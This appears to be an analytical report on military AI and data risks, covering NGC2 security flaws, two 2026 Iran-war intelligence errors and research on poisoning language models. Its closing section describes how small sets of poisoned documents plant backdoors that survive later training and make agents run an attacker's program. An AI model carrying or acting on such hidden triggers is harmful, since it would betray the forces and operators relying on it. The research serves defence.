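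Unlike a crash, a slight decline in performance is not obvious. Suppose an old model finds 90% of mines and a new one finds 85%. If the first ten drones test the new model on a total of 100 dummy mines, it will still find 90 or more by luck about one time in ten, and a model as good as the old one will find 85 or fewer about one time in fourteen. The force would need a few hundred dummies to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. Staged release therefore protects much less against a slight decline than against a crash, unless the force monitors the early group for a long time or tests it a great many times.

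The ALIS record problems are closer to this kind of failure, since they wasted time for years without stopping the fleet. But a mechanic could often see that ALIS was wrong by looking at the part. A crew whose model has missed a mine sees no sign of the error and may record the area as safe. If that record enters the training data, the next model may learn the same mistake.

CrowdStrike's engineers could fix the fault by finding the line of code that read past the end of the list and adding a check. A model has no single line that makes it miss a mine, so engineers have to retrain it and then test it again for anything the retraining has made worse. To notice a decline, a force has to keep testing after the release, for example by regularly laying dummy mines in known positions and counting how many its drones find.

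## The US Army's common battlefield data system

ALIS ties every F-35 to one central computer, and the US Army is now putting whole divisions, with their sensors, weapons and vehicles, on common data software under its Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) programme. In September 2025 an Army technology official warned that an enemy could get into the prototype and stay there unnoticed. The Army and its suppliers said they had dealt with the problems, and in 2026 the Army began sending the system to more units.

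### Four layers

The Army's older command systems each do one job, such as directing artillery or managing supplies, and they exchange data badly. The Army wants to replace them with a four-layer system, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). The transport layer is the radios and satellite links that carry data. The infrastructure layer is the computers and storage, some in the cloud and some able to work without it. The data layer gathers information and supplies it to all the applications, sometimes after AI software has analysed it. The application layer is what soldiers see on their screens, including a common map of friendly and enemy positions.

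The Army requested about $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal 2026. Almost 90% of that was for transport and infrastructure, and only $140 million, or 4%, was for the data layer, although every application depends on it.

For almost a year, Anduril and Lockheed Martin developed rival versions of the system, Anduril with the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado and Lockheed Martin with the 25th in Hawaii. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead a single data layer for both divisions and the units that follow. It runs on Lattice, the software on the boats that stopped together in May 2025. *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (U.S. Army, 2026) explains how the suppliers divide the work. *Anduril, Palantir Help US Army Achieve Data Baseline For NGC2 Modernization* (Bennet, 2026) describes Lattice and Palantir's Foundry as a "data mesh" that stretches from devices at the front to the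 cloud, with Foundry as the cloud part. A third company, Raft, supplies the registries of available data and the tools that convert one format into another.

Lockheed now helps install Lattice, the data layer made by its former rival Anduril. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reports that an Anduril manager hoped to finish moving the 25th Division to the common layer by the end of 2026. When the two divisions used different versions, a fault in one version would probably not have stopped the division using the other. Army officials had also told GAO that having several vendors let them revisit their choices. A single data layer makes it easier for the divisions to work together, but a fault in Lattice could now affect both.

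The applications are more varied. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* counts more than 40 from over 60 vendors, for jobs including planning, flying drones and electronic warfare. AFCEA's *Army Establishes the Way Forward With NGC2 Ecosystem* (2026) puts the number at 45 in August. In October the Army hired nine companies to build more, at a cost of $93.6 million over one year, according to Ceder's *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026).

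Anduril says that "No single company should control every element of the Army's command-and-control stack" (quoted in Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). Having a range of vendors makes it easier to replace a bad application, but the applications all draw on the same data layer, so a mistake there can still reach all of them.

### The goal for 2032

The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps, the headquarters above divisions, with all four layers by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO found in August 2026 that the Army could not tell whether this was achievable. The Army had no schedule beyond fiscal 2027 showing which units would get the system in which year, and no estimate of the system's lifetime cost. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to produce both.

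The goal looks tight on the available figures. Equipping the 4th Division costs more than $1 billion, and officials described an annual budget of several billion dollars, enough for two units a year. At that pace the other 14 would take seven years, and only six fiscal years remain. Funding is uncertain even in the short term. *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the commander of I Corps, the Pacific headquarters next in line, hopes to have NGC2 across his formation by the end of fiscal 2027 but said the pace depends on resources.

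A slow rollout has some of the advantages of a staged release, but the Army is also retiring older equipment over 30 months. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in September the corps became the first unit to give up an older network for the basic layers of NGC2 under a consolidated fielding process. A unit that has handed in its old radios and servers can't go back to them when the new system fails.

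### The memo of 5 September 2025

Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, was responsible for authorising the prototype. On 5 September 2025 he signed an internal memo that judged the prototype "very high risk". Breaking Defense first reported the memo. Reuters also saw it, and its account appears in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote. He added that the Army could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* reports that Chiulli also complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

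Nobody has reported the theft of an NGC2 account, but Chiulli's findings indicate roughly what a thief could have done with one. Suppose an intruder obtains the login of a clerk who orders spare parts for a battalion.

Chiulli found that any authorised user could reach all applications and data, whatever the user's clearance or need. With working access rules, the intruder using the clerk's password would see only orders for spare parts, which might reveal how many vehicles were broken. In the prototype, that password would have given him as much access as a general's, so he could have opened classified material that had nothing to do with the clerk's job.

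Suppose, using invented numbers, that a division has 10,000 accounts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. The chance that an intruder gets at least one is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. If only 50 accounts can open the most sensitive plans, the chance that he gets at least one of those is 1 − 0.9999^50, or 0.5%. Access rules don't make any single theft less likely, but they greatly reduce what the intruder gains from most thefts.

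The published accounts do not specify whether every user could change data as well as read it. If every user could, the intruder could have moved a friendly unit on the common map, and other units would have seen it in the wrong place. He could also have poisoned data that a model would learn from later.

According to the memo, the prototype kept no log of users' actions. A log automatically records who opened or changed what, and when. With one, security staff might notice a parts clerk reading artillery plans at three in the morning. After catching the intruder, they could list the records he had opened and correct any he had changed. Without a log, they would have to assume he had read everything and check every record he could have altered, and commanders might stop trusting sound data.

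The prototype ran applications from other companies that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. These numbers are hard to interpret because code scans commonly flag weaknesses that no attacker could use. But a serious vulnerability might have let the intruder run his own program on the Army's computers, and changing the clerk's password would then not have removed him. This is one way an intruder could get the "persistent undetectable access" that Chiulli feared.

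The three weaknesses also made each other worse. An intruder who breaks into an application may be able to get around access rules, so the rules depend on secure software. Logs might reveal the break-in, but if every account can open everything, the intruder may have already copied the plans by then.

### What the Army and the companies replied

Anduril called the findings "an outdated snapshot" and said that it had already addressed them in the normal course of development. This reply has some weight because the Army had awarded the contract only months earlier, and finding security holes is one purpose of a prototype. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the review had helped the Army sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and reduce the danger from them. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports him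 as saying that the Army acted on them immediately.

Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, an aggregator's summary, reports that Garciga said most problems took days or weeks to fix and that one application still needed work. Neither the Army nor Anduril published a list matching each flaw to its repair.

Palantir replied, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." This may be true, but it answers only part of the criticism. Chiulli's complaint about access concerned the whole system, and a system can let a clerk read secret plans even if one company's part of it has no coding errors.

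Speaking at an Army conference, evidently in October 2025, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, described tighter access rules as a goal yet to be achieved. "We really want to achieve that," he said, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. He had in mind attribute-based access control, in which each record carries labels, such as "secret" or "artillery", and each user has attributes, such as clearance, unit and job. When someone requests a record, the software compares its labels with the user's attributes and decides whether to release it. The method depends on correct labels. An artillery plan without its label might be open to a clerk, and a wrongly restricted warning might never reach the soldiers it concerns.

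In December 2025 a defence bill in Congress would have withheld half of NGC2's development money until the Army could show that the system worked, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Army still gave Anduril a contract in March 2026, worth up to $20 billion over ten years and covering all the company's commercial products. Chiulli praised such contracts in the announcement from the U.S. Army (2026), but he spoke about buying software quickly and did not mention the flaws he had listed six months before.

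### The exercise at Fort Irwin

In July 2026 the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 for ten days in a mock battle at Fort Irwin, in the Mojave Desert. AFCEA reports that nearly 9,000 soldiers took part and carried out more than 2,000 fire missions.

By then the Army had changed how it handled outside software. Joe Welch, who oversees the programme, told Axios that each application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Security teams keep scanning it afterwards, and the Army has excluded vendors that could not meet its requirements. If the Army does this consistently, it has resolved the complaint about unassessed software, although it has not published the results of the scans.

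A division officer also described an incident "during recent testing", which may or may not have been at Fort Irwin. Monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an intruder had compromised it. The outcome is not public, and the incident could have been an attack, a harmless bug or a planned drill.

Quarantine matters in a system like NGC2 because the data layer connects systems that used to be separate. Networks are traditionally defended by segmentation, which divides them into compartments so that an intruder in one cannot easily move to the next. The Army built NGC2 to remove many such barriers, and quarantine restores one after trouble starts. It works only if the monitoring tools notice the trouble in time, and an intruder who copies a few files a day may look like an ordinary user. An enemy could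 also provoke a false alarm to deprive soldiers of an application during a battle. Units therefore need a way to work without any application that the tools may switch off.

The quarantine suggests that the Army can now monitor what its software does, which Chiulli had found it could not do. But monitoring may not catch an intruder who logs in as the clerk and uses an approved application normally. The access rules would then have to stop him, and the incident provides no evidence about those rules.

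A change that made the tablet software easier for soldiers to use may also have made logins more attractive to steal. An earlier version required them to type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves and in moving vehicles. Commanders pressed the vendors to let soldiers log in once, while other security checks ran in the background. This was sensible, because people under fire will look for ways around a tedious procedure, as the F-35 mechanics did in peacetime. But an enemy who picks up a logged-in tablet has an account without stealing a password. How much he could do with it depends on the background checks, which the Army has not described.

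Reliability was mixed. Welch said the network stayed strong although the opposing force contested it persistently. But soldiers reported fairly frequent connection trouble and applications that lacked some of the data they needed, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Both accounts can be accurate, since a division's network can keep working while individual users lose their connections. Equipment also overheated, and soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) quoted Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, calling the system "functional but not optimized", but still declared it ready to expand.

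Some soldiers kept maps on whiteboards as a backup, mainly because they were still learning to use the tablets. A whiteboard is slow to update, but it does not need a connection and an intruder cannot change it remotely. It also gives a unit something to compare with the screen. If the screen shows a friendly company five kilometres from its position on the whiteboard, someone can call by radio before anyone opens fire. The Army would lose this check if units stopped using whiteboards once they were used to the tablets.

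### What the public tests leave open

In a May exercise, the same division fought through cyber and electronic attacks modelled on real threats, according to the U.S. Army. At Fort Irwin, message traffic from simulated units loaded the network as a larger battle would. But *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that the head of the simulation team still hoped to have a fuller model of non-kinetic effects, such as jamming and cyberattacks, by the next experiment. An earlier Army evaluation, which GAO describes, found the communications links resilient in a test in January and February, but noted that the test had not stressed them to their full capacity. It left a review of the system's vulnerabilities to later events.

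The best answer to Chiulli's memo would be a test in which an independent team gets one ordinary account, such as the parts clerk's, and tries to reach data that the clerk should not see. The team would record how far it got, whether it could alter anything, and how long the defenders took to notice. Army Cyber Command may have done something like this, since it has assessed NGC2's defences over the past year and passed its findings to the developers, but no public report describes such a trial or its results.

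The Army has good reasons not to publish a list of weaknesses, but it could release an overall verdict without listing them. The Pentagon's test office did this with WIN-T, an earlier Army network. According to Fortune (2016), the office warned publicly that WIN-T still had security weaknesses that put connected systems at risk, but did not disclose what they were. The Pentagon has since cut that office.

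### Secrets inside a model

Even perfect access rules for NGC2's data would not determine who may use a model trained on that data. A language model can be trained on a secret document or look it up when answering a question, and the rules work only for lookups.

In the simpler arrangement, the model's weights do not change. When someone asks a question, the software checks which documents that person may see and passes only those to the model, which answers from them. If the clerk asks about artillery plans, the model cannot quote them because it does not receive them. An administrator can change one setting to give the clerk access after a promotion to a post that needs the plans.

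Training on a document slightly adjusts a very large number of the model's weights, and the adjustments from thousands of documents end up mixed together. The original file keeps its label, but the label can't be attached to anything in the model because no group of weights corresponds to that file. Anyone allowed to question the model, including the clerk, can try to draw out what it learned.

In 2026, a defence official told MIT Technology Review that the Pentagon was considering letting companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on secret material, including surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. At the time, the companies' models could read classified data but not learn from it. The training would take place in accredited data centres. The Pentagon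 would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a security clearance. The Pentagon would first test the models' performance on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September officials described early deployments of "military-tuned" models. Tuning is additional training for a particular use. It is not known whether this tuning used classified data.

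These safeguards mostly restrict what the companies can see. They prevent an engineer at OpenAI from reading the surveillance reports, but they do not prevent a cleared user in one command from learning, through the model, what another command wanted to keep from him. Agencies already worry that using language models will expose secrets to the wrong people, and Fortune (2026) describes a small industry that helps them avoid this. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded one of the firms in it, estimates the market at about $2 billion. The problem is harder when a model has been trained on the secrets, because checking a user's clearance before fetching a document does not protect information already in the weights.

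A leak would not be certain, because models do not memorise everything they train on. They tend to repeat a passage more readily if it appears many times in the training data. A filter can also check each answer before the user sees it. But a filter that searches for an agent's name may miss an answer that gives his job, his city and the date he arrived. A model can also infer something secret by combining several harmless facts.

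The safest rule is to classify the model at the level of the most secret document in its training data and let only people cleared for all of that data use it. Most of the force then can't use the model, which defeats much of the purpose of sharing it. The Army could instead train a separate model for each group of users with the same permissions. That works for a few broad clearance levels but not for the finer divisions that secret work requires. If there are ten restricted subjects and people can be cleared for any combination of them, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of permissions.

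A more practical, mixed approach would be for the Army to train the shared model on material that all its users may see, and let it read more sensitive documents only when a cleared person asks. The model might be worse at recognising patterns that appear only in the secret material, but the Army could still correct its mistakes about access. If it found that a clerk could open artillery plans, it could close that access the same day. If the plans were in the model's weights, the Army would have to withdraw the model and retrain it without them, and it could not recall any copy that an enemy had already captured.

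## Two intelligence errors in the 2026 Iran war

The Army wants its common data layer to bring information quickly to everyone who needs it. Two American errors in the 2026 war with Iran came from opposite failures in sharing information. In the spring, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because people had shared and trusted a false report about its cargo. On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab that American records still listed as a military site. The old record survived because an analyst who noticed a change wrote it down in a tool that did not pass it on.

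### The report about the Chinese ship

CNN first reported the incident on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to the article, an intelligence report circulated across the US military warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The US had vowed to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons, so officers had reason to take the warning seriously.

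The claim began with a question about the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the manifest from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, into a chatbot. The question was natural, since a manifest may describe goods by trade names or codes that mean little to a non-specialist. CNN could not learn what the cargo really was, so outsiders can't judge how understandable the mistake was.

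The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted messages, and misidentified the cargo. Unless its answer listed sources, readers could not tell whether the conclusion rested on a manifest entry, an intercepted message or a public web page, which deserve different degrees of trust. They might also trust the conclusion more because it drew on secret intercepts, even if the intercepts had nothing to do with the mistaken part.

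Retellings of CNN's story differ on who brought the sources together. Report (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency, says the chatbot did. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed it both kinds of material. If the chatbot searched government files by itself, the analyst may never have seen the documents behind the answer. If the analyst supplied them, he or she would have had to reread them to check the answer.

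The analyst accepted the chatbot's guess as a finding, then used AI again to put it into the format of a standard intelligence report. Officials are used to relying on that format, presumably because someone has normally weighed the sources. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the result as "formatted like any other" report. Commanders who received it had little reason to suspect that it came from a chatbot. The people preparing to board probably knew even less, perhaps only the ship's name and supposed cargo.

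Four people told CNN the military planned to intercept the ship, according to Report. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and one other person said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence report and discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage.

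No account explains why they checked. If the check was routine, similar errors would probably be subject to it too, but if they checked because one officer happened to have doubts, the next false report might go undetected.

It is also unclear which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial or government product. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions the Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, but only as a possibility. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, a government chatbot would have been about as likely as a commercial one to make the mistake. If the chatbot was commercial, it is also unclear how secret intercepts got into it.

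The account relies entirely on unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's request for comment. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding.

### One claim repeated many times

News sites in several countries carried the story within days, but they were repeating CNN, so their versions all relied on the same set of sources. Intelligence officers use the term circular reporting for the same problem in their own work, when one claim reaches them through several channels and looks like several independent claims that agree.

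Suppose a commander has three reports that a ship is carrying weapons, and reports of this kind are wrong one time in ten. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.1^3, or 1 in 1,000. If the second and third restate the first, the chance is still 1 in 10. The reports look the same to the commander in both cases unless they give the source of each claim.

Nobody has said that this happened with the Chinese ship, but any unit that summarised the analyst's report for its own officers would have created such an echo. Chatbots can also create one. If a false report stays in government files, another chatbot can find it when a different analyst asks a different question. It could then cite a formal intelligence report for the claim, with no sign that a chatbot had made it up. The public accounts do not mention whether the military withdrew the report from every place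 it had reached.

The ship may not have been an isolated case. One of CNN's sources said similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and The Indian Express reports that officials felt AI was increasing the pressure to produce reports faster. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* cites several sources who thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. It also reports that different parts of the government use different tools, with no single standard for verifying their output. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to give about three million people access to such tools.

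None of this gives an error rate. Analysts also misread manifests without AI, and CNN's story doesn't compare how often they err with and without it, so the story can't show that chatbots make intelligence worse on average.

The incident suggests a danger in using one model everywhere. The officials who stopped the boarding checked how the report was produced. If they had instead just asked the same chatbot whether the cargo was nuclear, it might have consulted the same documents and given the same wrong answer.

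### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. Satellite images from 2013 show the school as part of that compound, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. By 2016 a fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026) found that the school's coloured walls were visible in satellite images as early as 2018. Later images showed playground markings. The school also had a website with photographs of its pupils and appeared in a local business listing.

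The strike destroyed the school and hit at least six buildings in the compound. Reuters found no other damage within five kilometres during the first days of the war, which suggests the attackers were aiming at these buildings. Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Trump administration has not publicly accepted responsibility.

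Counts of the dead differ. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab gave a final figure of 156 in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, carried by The Straits Times. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. According to Bloomberg, no other American targeting error this century has killed as many children.

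The Los Angeles Times investigated why the old record had not been corrected, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises its findings. In 2019 an analyst used a digital intelligence tool to flag changes at the site. According to SAN, the analyst had noticed that part of the former compound was now a fenced-off school. But the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, which still listed the building as a naval facility. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry.

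The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. The problem is older than the current AI tools, since American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

Old imagery may not fully explain the mistake. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, three years after the fence appeared. If that is right, planners already had a picture of a separate building with its own entrance, and the label no longer matched what the picture showed.

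### What investigators found about AI

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the findings come from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters. In March, Reuters' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* cited two sources who blamed old data but could not explain how it came to be used. Bloomberg later reported that investigators had identified flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes.

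The third cause was reliance on software to catch errors. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Palantir's Maven software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, however, has said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The officials' account does not imply that Maven introduced the error, and Bloomberg noted that there was no evidence that Palantir's software was at fault.

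There is less evidence for stronger claims about AI's role in the strike. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Maven, which included Anthropic's Claude model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. No public account shows that the school was one of them. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* concludes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack it. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Reuters that Central Command would have kept a list of possible Iranian targets for years, so the site may have been on a list before Maven processed it. A person working by hand from the same database would have seen the same wrong label.

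In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The comparison fits the targeting process better than the weapon, because a Tomahawk flies to a target that its operators have set, and whatever went wrong at Minab happened before launch.

AI may still have contributed by speeding up targeting. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise the targets. Software that makes this pace possible also reduces the attention each target gets, unless the force adds people to check. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had instead shrunk from ten people to one, according to CNN reporting from July relayed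 in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026).

According to the same CNN report, the targeting system carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review, but senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school. It remains unclear whether anyone at Central Command started an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

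### Recording where a claim came from

A provenance record is a history attached to a piece of data. It lists who or what produced each claim, when and from which sources, and who has changed it since. For the ship, a useful record might have shown that a chatbot had identified the cargo from one manifest entry and some intercepts, and that no specialist had confirmed the identification. An officer who read that before the aircraft took off could have called a specialist.

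The record would have to survive each step at which the claim's history was lost. When an analyst copies and pastes an answer, its history is lost, so the software has to carry the record along automatically, including into summaries and orders. The record also has to distinguish between using a chatbot to arrange the paragraphs and using one to determine what was in the ship. A simple "AI-assisted" label would not do this, and because analysts also use AI to fix layout or translate a page, the label would appear on nearly everything and readers would soon skip it.

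Even a complete record can mislead. The manifest and the intercepts were presumably genuine, and citing them might have made a report look more convincing. Someone would still have had to read them and check for any nuclear reference.

At Minab, a provenance record would have shown that the military label dated from before the fence was built. But commanders went ahead even though they had already been warned that records were old.

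### Expiry dates

An expiry date can be stricter than a warning, because once the date passes, the software keeps the target off strike lists until someone checks it again. With a two-year limit, the school's record would have expired about five times between when the fence appeared and the strike.

If each check against a fresh image takes two hours, 50 analysts working ten hours a day could check 1,000 targets in four days. That is a long time for a force under attack, but the United States and Israel started this war and could have done much of the checking in peacetime. Analysts had begun updating the Iranian records, starting with mobile and more threatening targets and leaving fixed sites like the one in Minab for later. That order makes sense if the main worry is enemy fire, but a force more worried about killing civilians would have started with fixed buildings close to homes and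 schools.

A strict rule also tempts people to renew records without looking. Staff had already reviewed the school building several times and left the entry as it was. If each review had renewed the record, it would have seemed current on the day of the strike, and no warning would have appeared. Renewal should therefore require a new image and a short statement of the building's current use.

Entries that protect a place need the opposite treatment. If a hospital's record lapses, the software should keep blocking strikes on it until someone shows that it is no longer a hospital.

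Expiry dates would not have prevented the error about the Chinese ship, because the report was new when the military acted on it and had been wrong from the start.

### Corrections that reach every copy

At Minab, an analyst's note correcting the official entry existed for about seven years. To use it, software would first have had to recognise that the note, which described a school, and the entry, which described a naval facility, referred to the same building. Coordinates would help, but an old entry may give a single point for a whole compound.

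Then somebody has to decide whether the note is right. If any analyst could remove a target with one note, analysts would remove some real targets by mistake, and an intruder could protect a missile store by marking it as a school. A safer method is to mark the target as disputed and block strikes on it until a second person has compared the two entries. This check would have added little delay here, because the military had years to settle the question.

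The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person. This might have worked at Minab, where the school was easy to find online, but it would miss a village clinic that nobody had put on a map. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. There is no public information on how well these tools work.

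For the ship, a correction would have had to reach everyone who had received the report, along with every summary and order based on it. That requires a list of recipients and a link from each later document back to the original. A paper copy, a retyped paragraph or a lost radio connection breaks the link. Any model trained on the report in the meantime would need retraining. A correction also can't start until somebody notices the error, and in this case aircraft were already flying. A message that took an hour to reach the boarding party might have arrived too late.

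Delays in the Minab inquiry may be holding back corrections. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, officials told Bloomberg that the main investigation had been all but complete for months, but that Pentagon leaders wanted to hold its report until after the November elections. An official said publicly that the investigation was still under way. Planners who use the target database need to know about any similar errors investigators found, whether or not the report is published. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether they have been told, and in July Trump was still threatening new large-scale strikes on Iran.

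## Experiments in which one compromise reached many copies of a model

An enemy could try to deliberately cause errors like the two accidental ones in the Iran war, either by corrupting the data a model learns from or by getting one running copy to mislead the others. Civilian researchers have tried both methods in experiments, mostly with language models.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model passes ordinary tests because they don't contain the trigger. If a force installs such a model on 100 platforms, all 100 have the backdoor, and the enemy chooses when to use it.

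Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, which would require an impractical amount of writing for a large model. The team instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their training data.

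The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training text. They also trained versions of the two smaller models with half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained each combination three times, for 72 models in all.

The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured this with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 points means the text is visibly damaged. In models of every size, 250 documents raised the score by more than 200 points, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same 250 documents worked on them while making up only 0.00016% of those models' training text.

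The team found the same pattern when tuning finished models. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. If this holds for military tuning, a force can't protect a model by adding more clean data.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant and to notice. A crew would switch off a model that started producing nonsense, but a model that quietly labelled mines as rocks would be far more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the study that more complex behaviour may not follow the same pattern, and that nobody knows whether the pattern continues in larger models. The study also did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into a usable product. In a smaller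 experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. An attacker can easily write 250 documents but will find it harder to get them into the training data. A navy that records its own sonar images has more control over what enters its training data than a company that collects web pages, but it loses some of that control if it starts from a commercial model trained on the web.

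### Backdoors that survive later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the missing step. They trained three small models on web text, up to 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The poisoned text was meant to plant a backdoor that would make an agent download and run an attacker's program.

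The backdoor survived. When the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally in the target's own files, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests. The smallest model's figure for the natural trigger was only 13.1%, so size made the problem worse. But the largest model had only 4 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

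The researchers also tried a much smaller dose of 2,500 documents with the rare trigger. In a single training run, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of prompts. That implies a low rate of at least one success in about 2,300 attempts (32 divided by 0.014), but a shared model gives the attacker many attempts. If the copies in a force met the trigger 10,000 times between them, they would issue the malicious command at least about four times.

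Hu and colleagues recommend tracking where training data comes from, but they expect filtering to be difficult. Poisoned documents can read like ordinary prose, and a filter would have to catch nearly all of them. They consider it more practical to control what an agent can do, by limiting its permissions, screening its commands and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These measures work even if nobody knows the trigger. If a drone's software only lets its model label sonar images, the model can't download a program, though it can still give a false label.

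A force could also search a model for backdoors before releasing it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors to test how well such searches work. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows what harmful behaviour to look for, but has no access to the training data. A force that buys a model from a supplier may be in a similar position.

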